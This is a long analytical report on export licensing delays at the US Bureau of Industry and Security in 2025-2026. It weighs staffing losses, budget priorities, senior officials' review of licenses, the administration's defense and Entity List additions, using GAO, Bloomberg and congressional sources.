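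Even before the departures of 2025, Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, told a House panel that the bureau's workload justified a "dramatically larger staff" and at least twice the budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*. The conservative Heritage Foundation also backs a budget increase in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, citing the $220.5 billion in applications that BIS handled in fiscal 2023 on a budget of $191 million. That comparison shows how much trade depends on a small agency, but it is weak evidence of how many reviewers the agency needs, because an application for a large sale does not necessarily take longer to review than one for a small sale.

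### Half as many applications again, and one more position

According to GAO, Export Administration had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while the number of applications BIS processed each year rose by 53% over roughly the same period.

| Measure | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Funded positions in Export Administration | 217 | 218 (fiscal 2024) | +0.5% |
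| Applications per position | about 114 | about 174 | +52% |
| Rulings on whether a particular transaction needed a license | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Requests to classify a product | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which agency controls a product | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |

BIS told the auditors that its workload had grown because of new controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and closer scrutiny of exports to China. In March 2020 it had also taken over the licensing of certain firearms from the State Department.

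Applications per position is a rough measure of workload. Fourteen of the 218 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and dividing by the 204 filled positions gives about 186 applications each. But not everyone in Export Administration reviews applications, since the unit also writes rules and negotiates with foreign governments. Some of its other work shrank. License applications, rulings, classification requests and agency reviews together rose by 34%, compared with 53% for applications alone.

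The ratio also gives an application to export rifles the same weight as one for a data center full of AI chips. GAO similarly objected to the bureau's own workload figures, which show how many tasks it completes but not how long each one takes.

Even with this heavier load, BIS took an average of only 38 days per application in fiscal 2023. So the long-term growth in applications did not by itself make licensing slow, but it probably left the unit with little spare capacity when staff left or cases became harder.

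BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52% after inflation, but hardly any of the added positions went to licensing. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and the new office for the technology supply chain received 104. Export Administration did benefit from emergency funding that Congress approved in 2022 in response to the war in Ukraine. BIS used the money to hire temporary staff, and later moved 30 of them into vacant permanent posts there.

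### No staffing plan since 2016

GAO found that BIS had no sound way to work out how many people Export Administration needed, and GAO did not reach a number of its own.

Federal guidance tells agencies to plan their workforce two to three years ahead. To do this well, they need to know how often each task comes up and how long it takes. BIS last did such planning for the whole bureau in 2016, when it produced a plan for how it should grow from fiscal 2018 through 2022. BIS stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not tell GAO whether anyone had used it after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

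Later efforts were narrower or harder to check. In 2021 a contractor estimated how many people the new supply chain office would need, but did not look at licensing or enforcement. In March 2024 BIS drew up what it called a workload assessment, which concluded that it needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS said it had used a staffing model to calculate the numbers, but when the auditors asked for the supporting analysis, BIS did not include the model in the material it sent.

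Officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual budget. In March 2025, for example, the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had approved for BIS, about 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee and its senior Democrat challenged the administration's authority to accept only part of the emergency money.

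Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation that BIS develop a long-term workforce plan. Without such a plan, there is no official staffing target that critics could use to show a shortage or that the bureau could use to show it has enough people.

### Who left

The personnel data that Bloomberg used show a drop of 101 employees, or 19%, at BIS. That implies a staff of about 530 in 2024 and about 430 in the spring of 2026. The 2024 figure is consistent with GAO's data, which show 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024.

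The bureau appears to have shrunk more than the department around it. The Commerce Department lost 14.7% of its workforce between December 2024 and January 2026, with 10,591 departures and 3,698 hires, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). A government-wide hiring freeze made it harder to replace people but allowed exemptions for national security jobs, so it may not have stopped BIS from hiring licensing officers.

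Warren wrote to Lutnick and Kessler that Commerce had lost roughly 20% of its staff and that this had contributed to major delays at BIS. Her source was GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which puts departures from Commerce in 2025 at 21% of its workforce. That figure covers the whole department, which has more than 40,000 people, and does not subtract new hires. It is close to the 19% for BIS only by coincidence. GAO's two June 2026 reports give no separate figure for BIS because GAO broke out only components with more than 10,000 employees.

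The losses within BIS were concentrated in two units. Export Administration lost nearly a fifth of its staff, or about 40 people, and the supply chain office lost about half of its roughly 85. Their combined loss of around 80 people suggests that enforcement lost relatively few. The sum is only approximate because it mixes departures with a net loss.

Some of Bloomberg's sources said that at least 15 of the people who left Export Administration were licensing officers. Bloomberg did not report how many licensing officers the unit originally had, so the share that left is unknown.

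Turnover was highest at the top. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had had three occupants. At least 13 officials at the level of division director or above had retired, resigned or been forced out, and nine of them had been at the bureau for a decade or more. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing, which covers AI chips. Some of the remaining senior officials were doing two jobs.

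Export Administration also had no permanent head in April 2026. The White House had withdrawn its nominee, Landon Heid, in 2025, and the acting head, Steven Haines, was due to move to another part of the Commerce Department.

Several of Bloomberg's sources said the International Policy Office was empty. BIS set up the office under Biden to work on policy toward particular countries and to coordinate controls with allies. Its staff did not decide license applications, but their departure may still matter for exports to allies because they handled that coordination.

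The unnamed person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg said many who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked after Trump took office. That may be why they left, but BIS would still need someone to do their work.

The same person's claim that applications fell by 15% is a better reply, because applications per employee in Export Administration would then have barely changed. This calculation assumes that BIS replaced nobody, and it counts a new licensing officer as equal to one with ten years' experience. The law firm Miller & Chevalier lists "significant personnel turnover" and the government shutdown among the reasons for slower licensing in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

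### Tariff investigations in the same unit

Export Administration also took on more work outside licensing. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security, after an investigation by Commerce. BIS carries out these investigations, and Trump has used them as the basis for tariffs on steel, cars, lumber, semiconductors and other goods.

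BIS opened a record 12 Section 232 tariff investigations between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). Their subjects range from copper to medical equipment and drones. The work continues after a tariff takes effect, because companies can ask BIS to include or exclude particular products.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that Export Administration handles both licensing and these investigations. It was therefore expanding its tariff work while it was losing about 40 people, including two directors who oversaw tariff analysis.

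It is unclear how much time this took away from licensing. An analyst who studies lumber imports might not otherwise have reviewed chip exports. But the two programs share a head and a budget, and semiconductor specialists could plausibly be useful to both. BIS asked Congress for 40 more positions for tariff work in fiscal 2027, a sign that it did not think its existing staff could keep up.

### More money, mainly for enforcement

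In its defense, BIS can point to its growing budget. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That was 23% more than the previous year's $191 million, a figure derived from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The person who defended the bureau told Bloomberg in April 2026 that it aimed to add 100 staff by July, almost exactly the number it had lost.

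However, Bloomberg reported that most of the new money was for enforcement jobs. This matches the administration's request. In the part of the budget that BIS classes as defense-related, the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows enforcement rising from $54.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $158.1 million, and Export Administration from $35.1 million to $41.4 million. Congress approved less than the total request of $303 million.

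BIS does not appear to have published how many of the 100 people it hired or where it assigned them. The available evidence suggests they went to enforcement. Sheppard Mullin wrote in June that agents hired in fiscal 2026 were already working on cases. In July, Kessler said the enforcement unit had 299 positions, up from the 247 that GAO counted for fiscal 2024, but did not say how many were filled. Warren asked later that month how many of the vacated positions BIS had refilled and whether reduced staffing was the reason for longer processing times, but no answer appears to be public.

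For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). The main increases are these:

| Purpose | Added funding | Added positions |
|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | $179 million | 370 |
| Export Administration: engineers and technical experts | $11.7 million | 38 |
| Export Administration: tariff investigations | $20 million | 40 |
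| Technology supply chain office | none | none |

Of the items in the request, the 38 engineers come closest to helping with licensing, but their job would be to support enforcement. Kessler said they would make "licensing determinations", which are rulings on whether a particular transaction needed a license. Prosecutors need such a ruling to show that a shipment was illegal. The engineers would do little for exporters waiting for decisions on new applications, unless they also had time to advise licensing officers.

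Kessler himself argued that BIS was understaffed, but only in enforcement, where officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to licensing officers, because the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge for applications.

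Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, also urged Congress to approve the requested increase. The group had protested against the withholding of the $20 million a year earlier.

The law firm Sheppard Mullin found no mention of the licensing backlog in the bureau's justification for its funding request. It warned clients that their applications might not be processed any faster even if Congress approved the full amount.

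## The case that senior officials hold licenses back

Hiring more licensing officers would do little to speed up an application that is waiting for the head of the bureau. A former BIS chief, two Democrats in Congress and several of Bloomberg's unnamed sources put much of the blame for the delays on Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who they say have taken over decisions that career staff used to make. One of the Democrats, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, sits on the House committee that oversees export controls. She told Bloomberg that much of the dysfunction at BIS seemed to come from its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff".

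Trade lawyers disagree about the cause of the near standstill in licensing. Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative now at the law firm Gibson Dunn, blamed staff cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He was relaying what the firm had heard.

### Who reviews a license

Several people told Bloomberg that earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications, but that Kessler has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every license. He now has a computer system that speeds up these reviews and lets him block any license.

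All these sources are anonymous, and so is the person who defended the bureau. That person agreed that the administration had taken more control of the agency's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. Kessler has publicly defended a stricter approach, telling Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had "rubber-stamped" licenses, even for sensitive technology, before Trump returned to office.

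William Reinsch, who ran the bureau in the 1990s, has made the accusation under his own name. In *Management Matters*, a 2026 column for CSIS, he wrote that the current leadership had ordered the under secretary to review all applications and that this had caused a growing backlog. Reinsch did not explain how he knew of the order. His evidence for the backlog was the CSIS survey of exporters, which measured how long companies waited but could not show who was holding their applications.

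The practice seems to have begun before Kessler's tenure. James Rockas, acting under secretary in February 2025, asked to review licenses during that month's pause. More than a dozen former officials, industry representatives and lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that BIS had not explained what Rockas and others were looking for. Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, thought licensing could "go back to normal" once Lutnick started and BIS filled its other senior posts, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). But officials reinstated the pause in late March, after Lutnick and Kessler had taken office.

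Lutnick's part is harder to establish. Several people told Bloomberg that he often demanded the final word and had delayed everything from chip licenses to staff travel. The person who defended the bureau called this account false. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that some former Commerce officials described his tenure as one of "chaos" and "micromanaging". Their description fits the Bloomberg account but supports the claim about licenses only indirectly, because their main complaint was that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

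### Why one reviewer can become a bottleneck

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or roughly 122 per working day. If Kessler spent five minutes on each, he would need about ten hours a day. At two minutes each, he would need about four hours, which would leave little time to run the bureau, and two minutes is too short to study a complicated sale.

A queue forms when applications reach a reviewer faster than he clears them. If Kessler traveled for a week, about 610 applications would be waiting when he returned. If he then cleared 10% more applications each day than arrived, he would need about ten weeks to catch up. A larger staff below him would not shorten this queue and might lengthen it, because finished cases would reach him sooner.

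Whether this happens depends on how the computer system works, which Bloomberg's sources did not describe in detail. Most applications would lose no time if BIS issues each license unless Kessler steps in, but all of them would have to wait for him if each one needs his approval. Bloomberg's account of a power to "review and veto" fits either design, while Reinsch's account implies that Kessler must approve each license.

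Kessler could also let routine cases through and read only the sensitive ones. If he read one application in ten, he would have about 12 a day and could spend half an hour on each. The delay would then fall on a small group of exporters and barely show in the official figures. An extra 20 days for one application in ten raises the average by only two days, the same as the rise from 60 days in 2024 to 62 in 2025.

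That small difference weakens the broadest version of the accusation. If every license had waited weeks for Kessler, the 2025 average should have risen by more than two days, unless other parts of the process became faster. However, the average excludes applications BIS has not yet decided, which are the ones a senior official would be holding.

The licensing rules allow time for such a review. Kessler could hold an undisputed application from day 39 to day 90, about seven weeks, without exceeding the limit.

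### Phone calls and well-connected lawyers

When companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to call him to get a license approved, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. Reinsch wrote that the one reliable way to get action was for a senior company official to meet the under secretary in person. If these accounts are right, the order in which BIS decides applications depends partly on who can reach Kessler.

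A call from a company doesn't increase the number of applications an official can read in a day, so if it moves that company's application forward, the others wait longer. The chief executive of a large chip company can probably get a call returned, but a small sensor maker may not know whom to ask for. A company's size is also a poor guide to the security risk of its exports.

Some companies in the CSIS survey hired lawyers with personal ties to BIS officials, which raises a similar question of fairness. The government doesn't offer faster service for a fee, but an exporter can pay such a lawyer to find out how its application is going. The companies did not report that these lawyers got them faster decisions. But a company that knows its application is stuck can warn its customer or change the sale, while a competitor without such a lawyer has to guess whether its own is stuck.

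Two lawyers at Gibson Dunn, which advises companies on export controls, see opportunities in the new arrangement. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026) advised exporters to show licensing officers how a sale would serve the administration's priorities. An exporter of leading-edge chips, for example, could argue that the sale would help spread American AI technology abroad. They thought this approach might win licenses that earlier administrations would not have granted.

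Close control by the under secretary also weakens the right to appeal, because the official who decides a company's appeal may be the one who blocked its license.

### Waiting for a policy

Some applications may be late because nobody below Kessler or Lutnick knows how to decide them. These applications stay in a policy hold even after the licensing officer and the other departments have finished their checks.

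Exporters and their lawyers suspect that senior officials have held back many applications for China, but they are inferring this from the lack of an answer. BIS does not appear to publish how many applications are on hold.

Nvidia's sales to China suggest how much can depend on senior officials. In the summer of 2025 the company was still waiting for its H20 licenses. But by late 2026 Kessler had pushed staff to speed up approvals of the more powerful H200 for Chinese buyers, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, senior officials can speed up licenses as well as delay them, and an exporter's wait depends on whether its sale suits current policy.

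The affiliates rule of September 2025, which covered companies part-owned by Entity List firms, is the best-documented case of a policy that changed during trade talks. It took effect on one day's notice and, according to Timura and Toussaint, brought tens of thousands of additional parties under the controls. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and apply for licenses they had not needed before. Small and medium-sized companies without large compliance departments had the most trouble. BIS suspended the rule on November 10, about six weeks after issuing it, as part of the truce with China.

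Timura and Toussaint say this use of export rules as a bargaining chip departs from past practice. The person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg said the unnamed sources misrepresented how the rule was introduced. But the public dates of the rule and its suspension show that exporters had to prepare for a major change that the government soon set aside.

BIS has extended the suspension only to January 10, 2027, so a company planning a February delivery to an affected buyer still cannot be sure whether it will need a license. There is no public estimate of how many days the rule added to the average application.

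### Less contact with exporters

Critics can cite Kessler's own words as evidence that BIS has lost contact with industry. Export Compliance Daily obtained a recording of a staff meeting on March 27, 2025, and described it in *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025). Kessler told employees that communication with people outside the bureau should be "very cabined-in". They could discuss a company's own pending application, but little else. He said BIS would be deliberating on sensitive matters that could move markets, and that officials had to trust one another not to share them.

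This was less than a ban on talking to applicants. Two lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) the next month that they still spoke with BIS officials who oversaw particular technologies, and that they believed Kessler's order was aimed only at sensitive discussions of future policy. An August 2025 Reuters story, republished by Maritime Professional, cited sources who said that some communication continued, especially about license applications. It also reported staff complaints that Kessler micromanaged the bureau and had them log meetings with industry on a spreadsheet.

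CSIS nevertheless found that companies had less visibility into the status of their applications, and Zheng found that they considered the export control agencies unwilling to engage with industry. As late as November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) described the Commerce Department as concentrating on enforcement and "engaging less with industry".

Reinsch said BIS had also cut back other communication with industry. It had reduced compliance training and had not scheduled its long-standing update conference, where officials explain new rules to exporters. It had also let its technical advisory committees become inactive. Industry specialists advise the bureau on technology and controls through these committees, but the committees do not decide applications, so their inactivity would not by itself stop a license.

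Less contact between BIS and industry could still make licensing slower and less accurate. Reinsch argued that many high-tech products have a shelf life of only a few years and that the people who make them understand them best. A licensing officer who has lost touch with these people may need longer to judge what a new chip can do. An exporter who cannot learn what BIS is worried about may also file an application it would otherwise have changed or dropped, which adds to the reviewers' work. Reinsch ran the bureau when it worked more closely with industry, so he may favor that approach.

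Kessler also wanted less of the customary contact with allied governments. At the March meeting, he said that BIS would shift away from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, and end its work in a US-EU technology council. He said the United States had no time for more "structured dialogue" while it competed with China. A month earlier, he had told senators that working with allies was critical. These talks cover which goods countries should control, so ending them does not directly delay a license for a Japanese or Canadian buyer.

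### Senator Warren's questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick and Kessler on July 29, 2026, that Kessler might be contributing to the delays by "stalling license applications to review copious amounts of documents" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her source was a Politico article, so the letter is not independent evidence that he did so. The letter is useful for its questions, because answers to several of them could settle points that now depend on anonymous accounts.

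| What Warren asked | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Do Lutnick and Kessler personally review applications, and under what circumstances? | Whether senior review is routine or limited to sensitive cases |
| Is BIS refusing to process certain applications? | Whether policy holds exist and which exports they affect |
| How many applications did BIS receive, compared with the number it processed? | Whether the backlog grew or companies simply applied less |
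| Do the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy meet regularly? | Whether disputed applications are waiting for a meeting |

These two bodies matter more for licensing than the dormant industry committees because they settle disagreements between the departments. If they rarely met, disputed cases would pile up even if every reviewer finished on time. Warren asked whether they were meeting but offered no evidence that they had stopped.

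Warren also requested the missing annual report for 2024 and asked whether BIS restricted its employees' routine discussions with trading partners. Her deadline passed in August, and no reply from Lutnick or Kessler appears to be public. She can question Lutnick in person at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 17.

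## The administration's case: closer review within the legal limit

Trump administration officials argue that the Biden administration approved exports with too little thought, and that BIS now examines applications properly and still decides well within the time the rules allow. On this view, senior officials who ask to see applications are doing their job.

In the Bloomberg story that TTNews reprinted, White House spokesman Kush Desai said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions with serious security consequences ended when Trump took office. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler made the same charge before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026, and added that too many businesses had come to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business". He did not mention how long licenses take in his prepared testimony.

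The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the fullest version of this argument in its annual report to Congress for fiscal 2025. It says it processed licenses "expeditiously", in an average of 62 days against a legal limit of 90. It lists an end to rubber-stamping among the year's achievements, along with higher penalties and new controls on Nvidia's H20 chip.

### Whether approval was too easy before

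BIS refused very few applications under Biden. In fiscal 2023, it approved 85% of the applications it processed and denied 2%, according to a Reuters story carried by Marine Link. Even for Chinese companies on the Entity List, it denied only 8% of applications in early 2022, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released under then-chairman Michael McCaul. GAO recorded a complaint from other departments that BIS had removed license conditions without consulting them, which also supports the charge of lax review.

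However, a low denial rate can have an innocent cause. Exporters can look up the review policy for each listed company, so they mostly apply for sales likely to be approved. BIS made this point under Biden in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), its reply to McCaul's figures. BIS said that all four departments had reviewed every license and that most of the exports were low-technology goods.

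Denials also account for only some of the applications that fail. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) covers 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List from 2018 through 2023. BIS approved 2,641 of them, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion. A third of the applications and more than 60% of their value were therefore not approved, which makes it unlikely that BIS was approving applications automatically. Some exporters may have corrected a returned application and succeeded later.

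The annual report for 2025 gives no overall approval or denial rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS became stricter with exporters in general or only with the buyers it chose to highlight.

### From 2,100 licenses to 16

As evidence of closer review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new licenses for listed companies, for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries.

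The comparison covers four years under Biden but only nine months of 2025. The monthly average still fell sharply, from about 44 licenses to fewer than two, and the administration can reasonably call that a change of policy.

However, the count of 16 licenses could come from careful review or from no review at all, because an application in a policy hold produces no license, just as a denied one does. BIS did not report how many applications for listed companies it received, denied or left undecided.

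Blaming Biden alone for the earlier approvals is also unfair. BIS said in 2024 that many of them followed policies set for Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term. Those policies called for case-by-case review of some exports instead of a presumption of denial. Between November 2020 and April 2021, under both presidents, suppliers received 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC, according to a Reuters story in VnExpress. Some of the Huawei licenses were for office furniture and exercise equipment, because a 2020 rule had extended the license requirement to many foreign-made goods. Biden's officials could have tightened these policies, as McCaul told them at the time.

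The Entity List is also too small a part of the bureau's work to explain slow licensing elsewhere. Applications involving listed Chinese companies averaged about 660 a year from 2018 through 2023 and peaked at 1,751 in 2021. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023, so even the peak would have been less than 5% of that total. Listed companies in other countries would add to the share, but denying licenses to supply Huawei doesn't require BIS to take longer over unrelated sales to Canadian or Japanese companies.

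### Higher penalties and few checks on buyers

BIS also cites its enforcement record, and Kessler clearly prefers that Congress judge him on it. He told the July hearing he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global (2026). Red Flags Rising's *BIS’s New Enforcement KPI* (2026), a podcast episode on the hearing, highlighted his emphasis on enforcement rather than new rules and Entity List additions.

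| Enforcement result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

A few large cases can greatly change these totals. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, accounted for $95 million of the administrative penalties in 2025. Without that case, the total would have been about $13 million, only slightly more than in 2024. Kessler testified that the 2026 total was already double that of 2025, but the $252 million penalty on Applied Materials alone is enough to account for this. The 45% rise in indictments is better evidence of a general increase in enforcement.

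Stronger enforcement might persuade companies to apply for licenses they would otherwise skip. But it is weak evidence about how BIS reviews applications, because the penalties are for exports that broke the rules.

A rise in pre-license checks on foreign buyers would be a more direct sign of closer review. BIS completed 54 of these in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 560 applications it processed in calendar 2025, but gave no earlier figure. Its other 1,786 checks on buyers came after shipment. With so few pre-license checks, any closer review must have consisted mainly of officials in Washington reading files, and the checks themselves can't have delayed many licenses.

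### Agreements in place of country caps

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the number of AI chips that many countries could buy. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS under secretary in Trump's first term, gave Bloomberg the fullest defense of the new approach. She praised Kessler for replacing the caps with confidential license requirements that BIS sets case by case, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). She called these requirements more stringent and said the move had "threaded the needle".

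There is a good argument for using agreements rather than caps. A cap limits how many chips a country gets but does little to control who uses them, whereas an agreement can attach conditions to a particular buyer and data center. The annual report describes the Gulf deals as allowing "key military allies" to invest in American chips under strong security conditions. This kind of control takes more of officials' time, so some delay may be unavoidable.

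However, case-by-case review is only as strict as the officials who carry it out, as Nikakhtar herself has pointed out. In a 2024 podcast interview, she complained that the government had moved Huawei to case-by-case review and said such reviews had historically approved more than 90% of applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected* (2024). Biden's BIS also thought country-wide controls on particular technologies were more durable and effective than relying only on individual companies and license reviews. Nikakhtar has known Kessler for more than a decade. The terms she praised are confidential, so outsiders can't check how strict they are.

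One of Nikakhtar's two examples changed within three months. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gave the UAE government, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American AI companies access to AI chips without a license starting July 10. Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to approve them. BIS now examines such a buyer once instead of reviewing each sale, which is faster for exporters but differs from the policy Nikakhtar had described. BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 applications a year, too few to affect the average approval time for all licenses.

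BIS also loosened its China policy for some powerful chips in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved more than 879,000, including exports to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War designates as Chinese military companies.

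That designation is separate from the Entity List, so these approvals do not contradict the count of 16. The administration could add that approving about a quarter of the chips requested is selective. It could also cite Kessler's testimony that very few H200s had shipped by July, although BIS had approved roughly $10 billion in licenses for them, according to Legis1 (2026). But the committee's totals do not show whether BIS had refused the other chips or not yet decided, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that review became stricter across the board.

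The "nimble and hands-on approach" that Desai described can involve less review. In June 2026, Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of its new models. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that such letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licenses. Commerce partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

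### The shutdown, fewer applications and departing staff

The bureau's unnamed defender cited the shutdown and a fall in applications to Bloomberg, and together these could explain the whole drop in licenses processed in 2025. If applications fell by 15% and all licensing work stopped for 43 days, BIS would have processed about 25% fewer applications than in 2024, which matches the drop Bloomberg's other sources described.

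This calculation is the most favorable to the administration, since BIS told Congress only that the shutdown had slowed reviews. It explains the number of decisions better than the time they took, because 15% fewer applications should have made reviews faster, at least outside the shutdown.

If BIS kept pace with new applications in 2024, a 15% fall in applications and a 25% fall in decisions would have increased its backlog by about 4,000 cases by the end of 2025. This is a rough estimate because both percentages come from anonymous sources. Some exporters may also have put off applying because they knew about the pause early that year, so the delays may have caused part of the fall in applications.

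The bureau's defender also described many of those who left as unwilling to change how they worked, so the administration can treat some departures as an acceptable consequence of ending lax habits. But nine of the senior officials who left had worked under presidents of both parties and had already adapted to policy changes. Closer review also takes more skilled work per application, so the bureau needs their experience more.

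### What an average under 90 days leaves out

The 90-day limit applies to each application, so an average of 62 days can't show whether BIS met it. If every application had taken 62 days, none would have been late. But if BIS had decided 80% of applications in 40 days and the rest in 150, the average would still be 62 days, and about 6,100 of the year's 30,500 applications would have exceeded the limit.

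BIS did not report how many applications passed 90 days. It could fairly answer that some of them were still within the limit because the count can be paused for permitted reasons. Publishing the number with the reasons would resolve that question. A bill from Rep. Gregory Meeks would require BIS to do this every quarter for applications pending for at least 90 days. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Meeks's office, Republican co-sponsor Darrell Issa praised the bureau's "innovative and groundbreaking efforts" and said the legislation would give companies more certainty.

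The 60-day average for 2024 gives the administration a better argument, because it suggests that the stricter approach added only two days. But it also weakens the administration's claim that Biden's officials rubber-stamped licenses, since they took almost as long to process them.

BIS can also dispute the complaint that it stopped talking to exporters. Its exporter services office answered 35,516 phone calls and emails in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before, though some of these may have been about late licenses. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) gives the full account of the US-China Business Council's July survey of companies that trade with China. Only 30% of respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a moderate or great extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies, such as those at Defense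 and Energy. Those agencies also review exports for security risks, so resentment of strict scrutiny probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The administration could argue that the licenses in question for allied countries were not routine, since the bureau's defender said that only possible missile uses or blacklisted buyers trigger the requirement. The July rule on the UAE supports a similar point about AI chips. In it, BIS said it was enforcing the license requirement for the most powerful chips only for certain groups of countries that raise security concerns, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Most sales to ordinary Japanese or Canadian buyers would fall outside that requirement.

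If so, the Semiconductor Industry Association's 76-day average could reflect a small set of difficult cases that warranted a long review. BIS could test this by publishing how long licenses for allies took before and after the change of administration, and how many involved a missile risk or a blacklisted buyer.

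## The security critics' case: the bureau is also slow to restrict

Some critics in Congress, from both parties, think BIS does more harm by being slow to stop exports than by being slow to approve them. An American company can lose a sale while waiting for a license, but a late restriction can let a suspect buyer collect more advanced chips, which the US government has little hope of getting back. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly made a similar complaint about the Commerce Department.

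These critics don't necessarily side with the exporters. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained in July about both slow licenses and missing restrictions. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain why he chose "to sell advanced chips". Someone with Kennedy's concern could accept long waits for licenses as a consequence of caution.

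### Nine months without a new name

The critics point mainly to the Entity List. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren wrote that BIS had added no one to the list since October 9, 2025. She argued that the list needs constant updates because businesses use shell companies to evade controls. If a listed firm's owners set up a new company, American suppliers may be able to sell to it without a license until BIS finds and lists it.

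| Period | Additions to the Entity List |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 185 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 463 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 465 |
| 2025 | 142 |
| October 10, 2025, to late July 2026 | none, by Warren's count |
| November 23, 2026 | 7 |

Warren's letter is inconsistent about the number of additions in 2026. She asks in one question why there had been only four, but elsewhere she counts four Federal Register updates from BIS that year, so she probably mixed up the two figures. Four additions in seven months would still be very few.

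The 142 additions in 2025 are the best evidence against the charge that BIS stopped using the list. That total is not far below the figure for fiscal 2013, and the 2022 and 2023 totals are a demanding standard because they cover the period after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But if Warren's date is right, BIS made all 142 additions by October 9, then went from about 15 a month to none.

The number of additions is only a rough guide to how well the list works, because one large buyer of AI chips can matter more than dozens of small trading firms.

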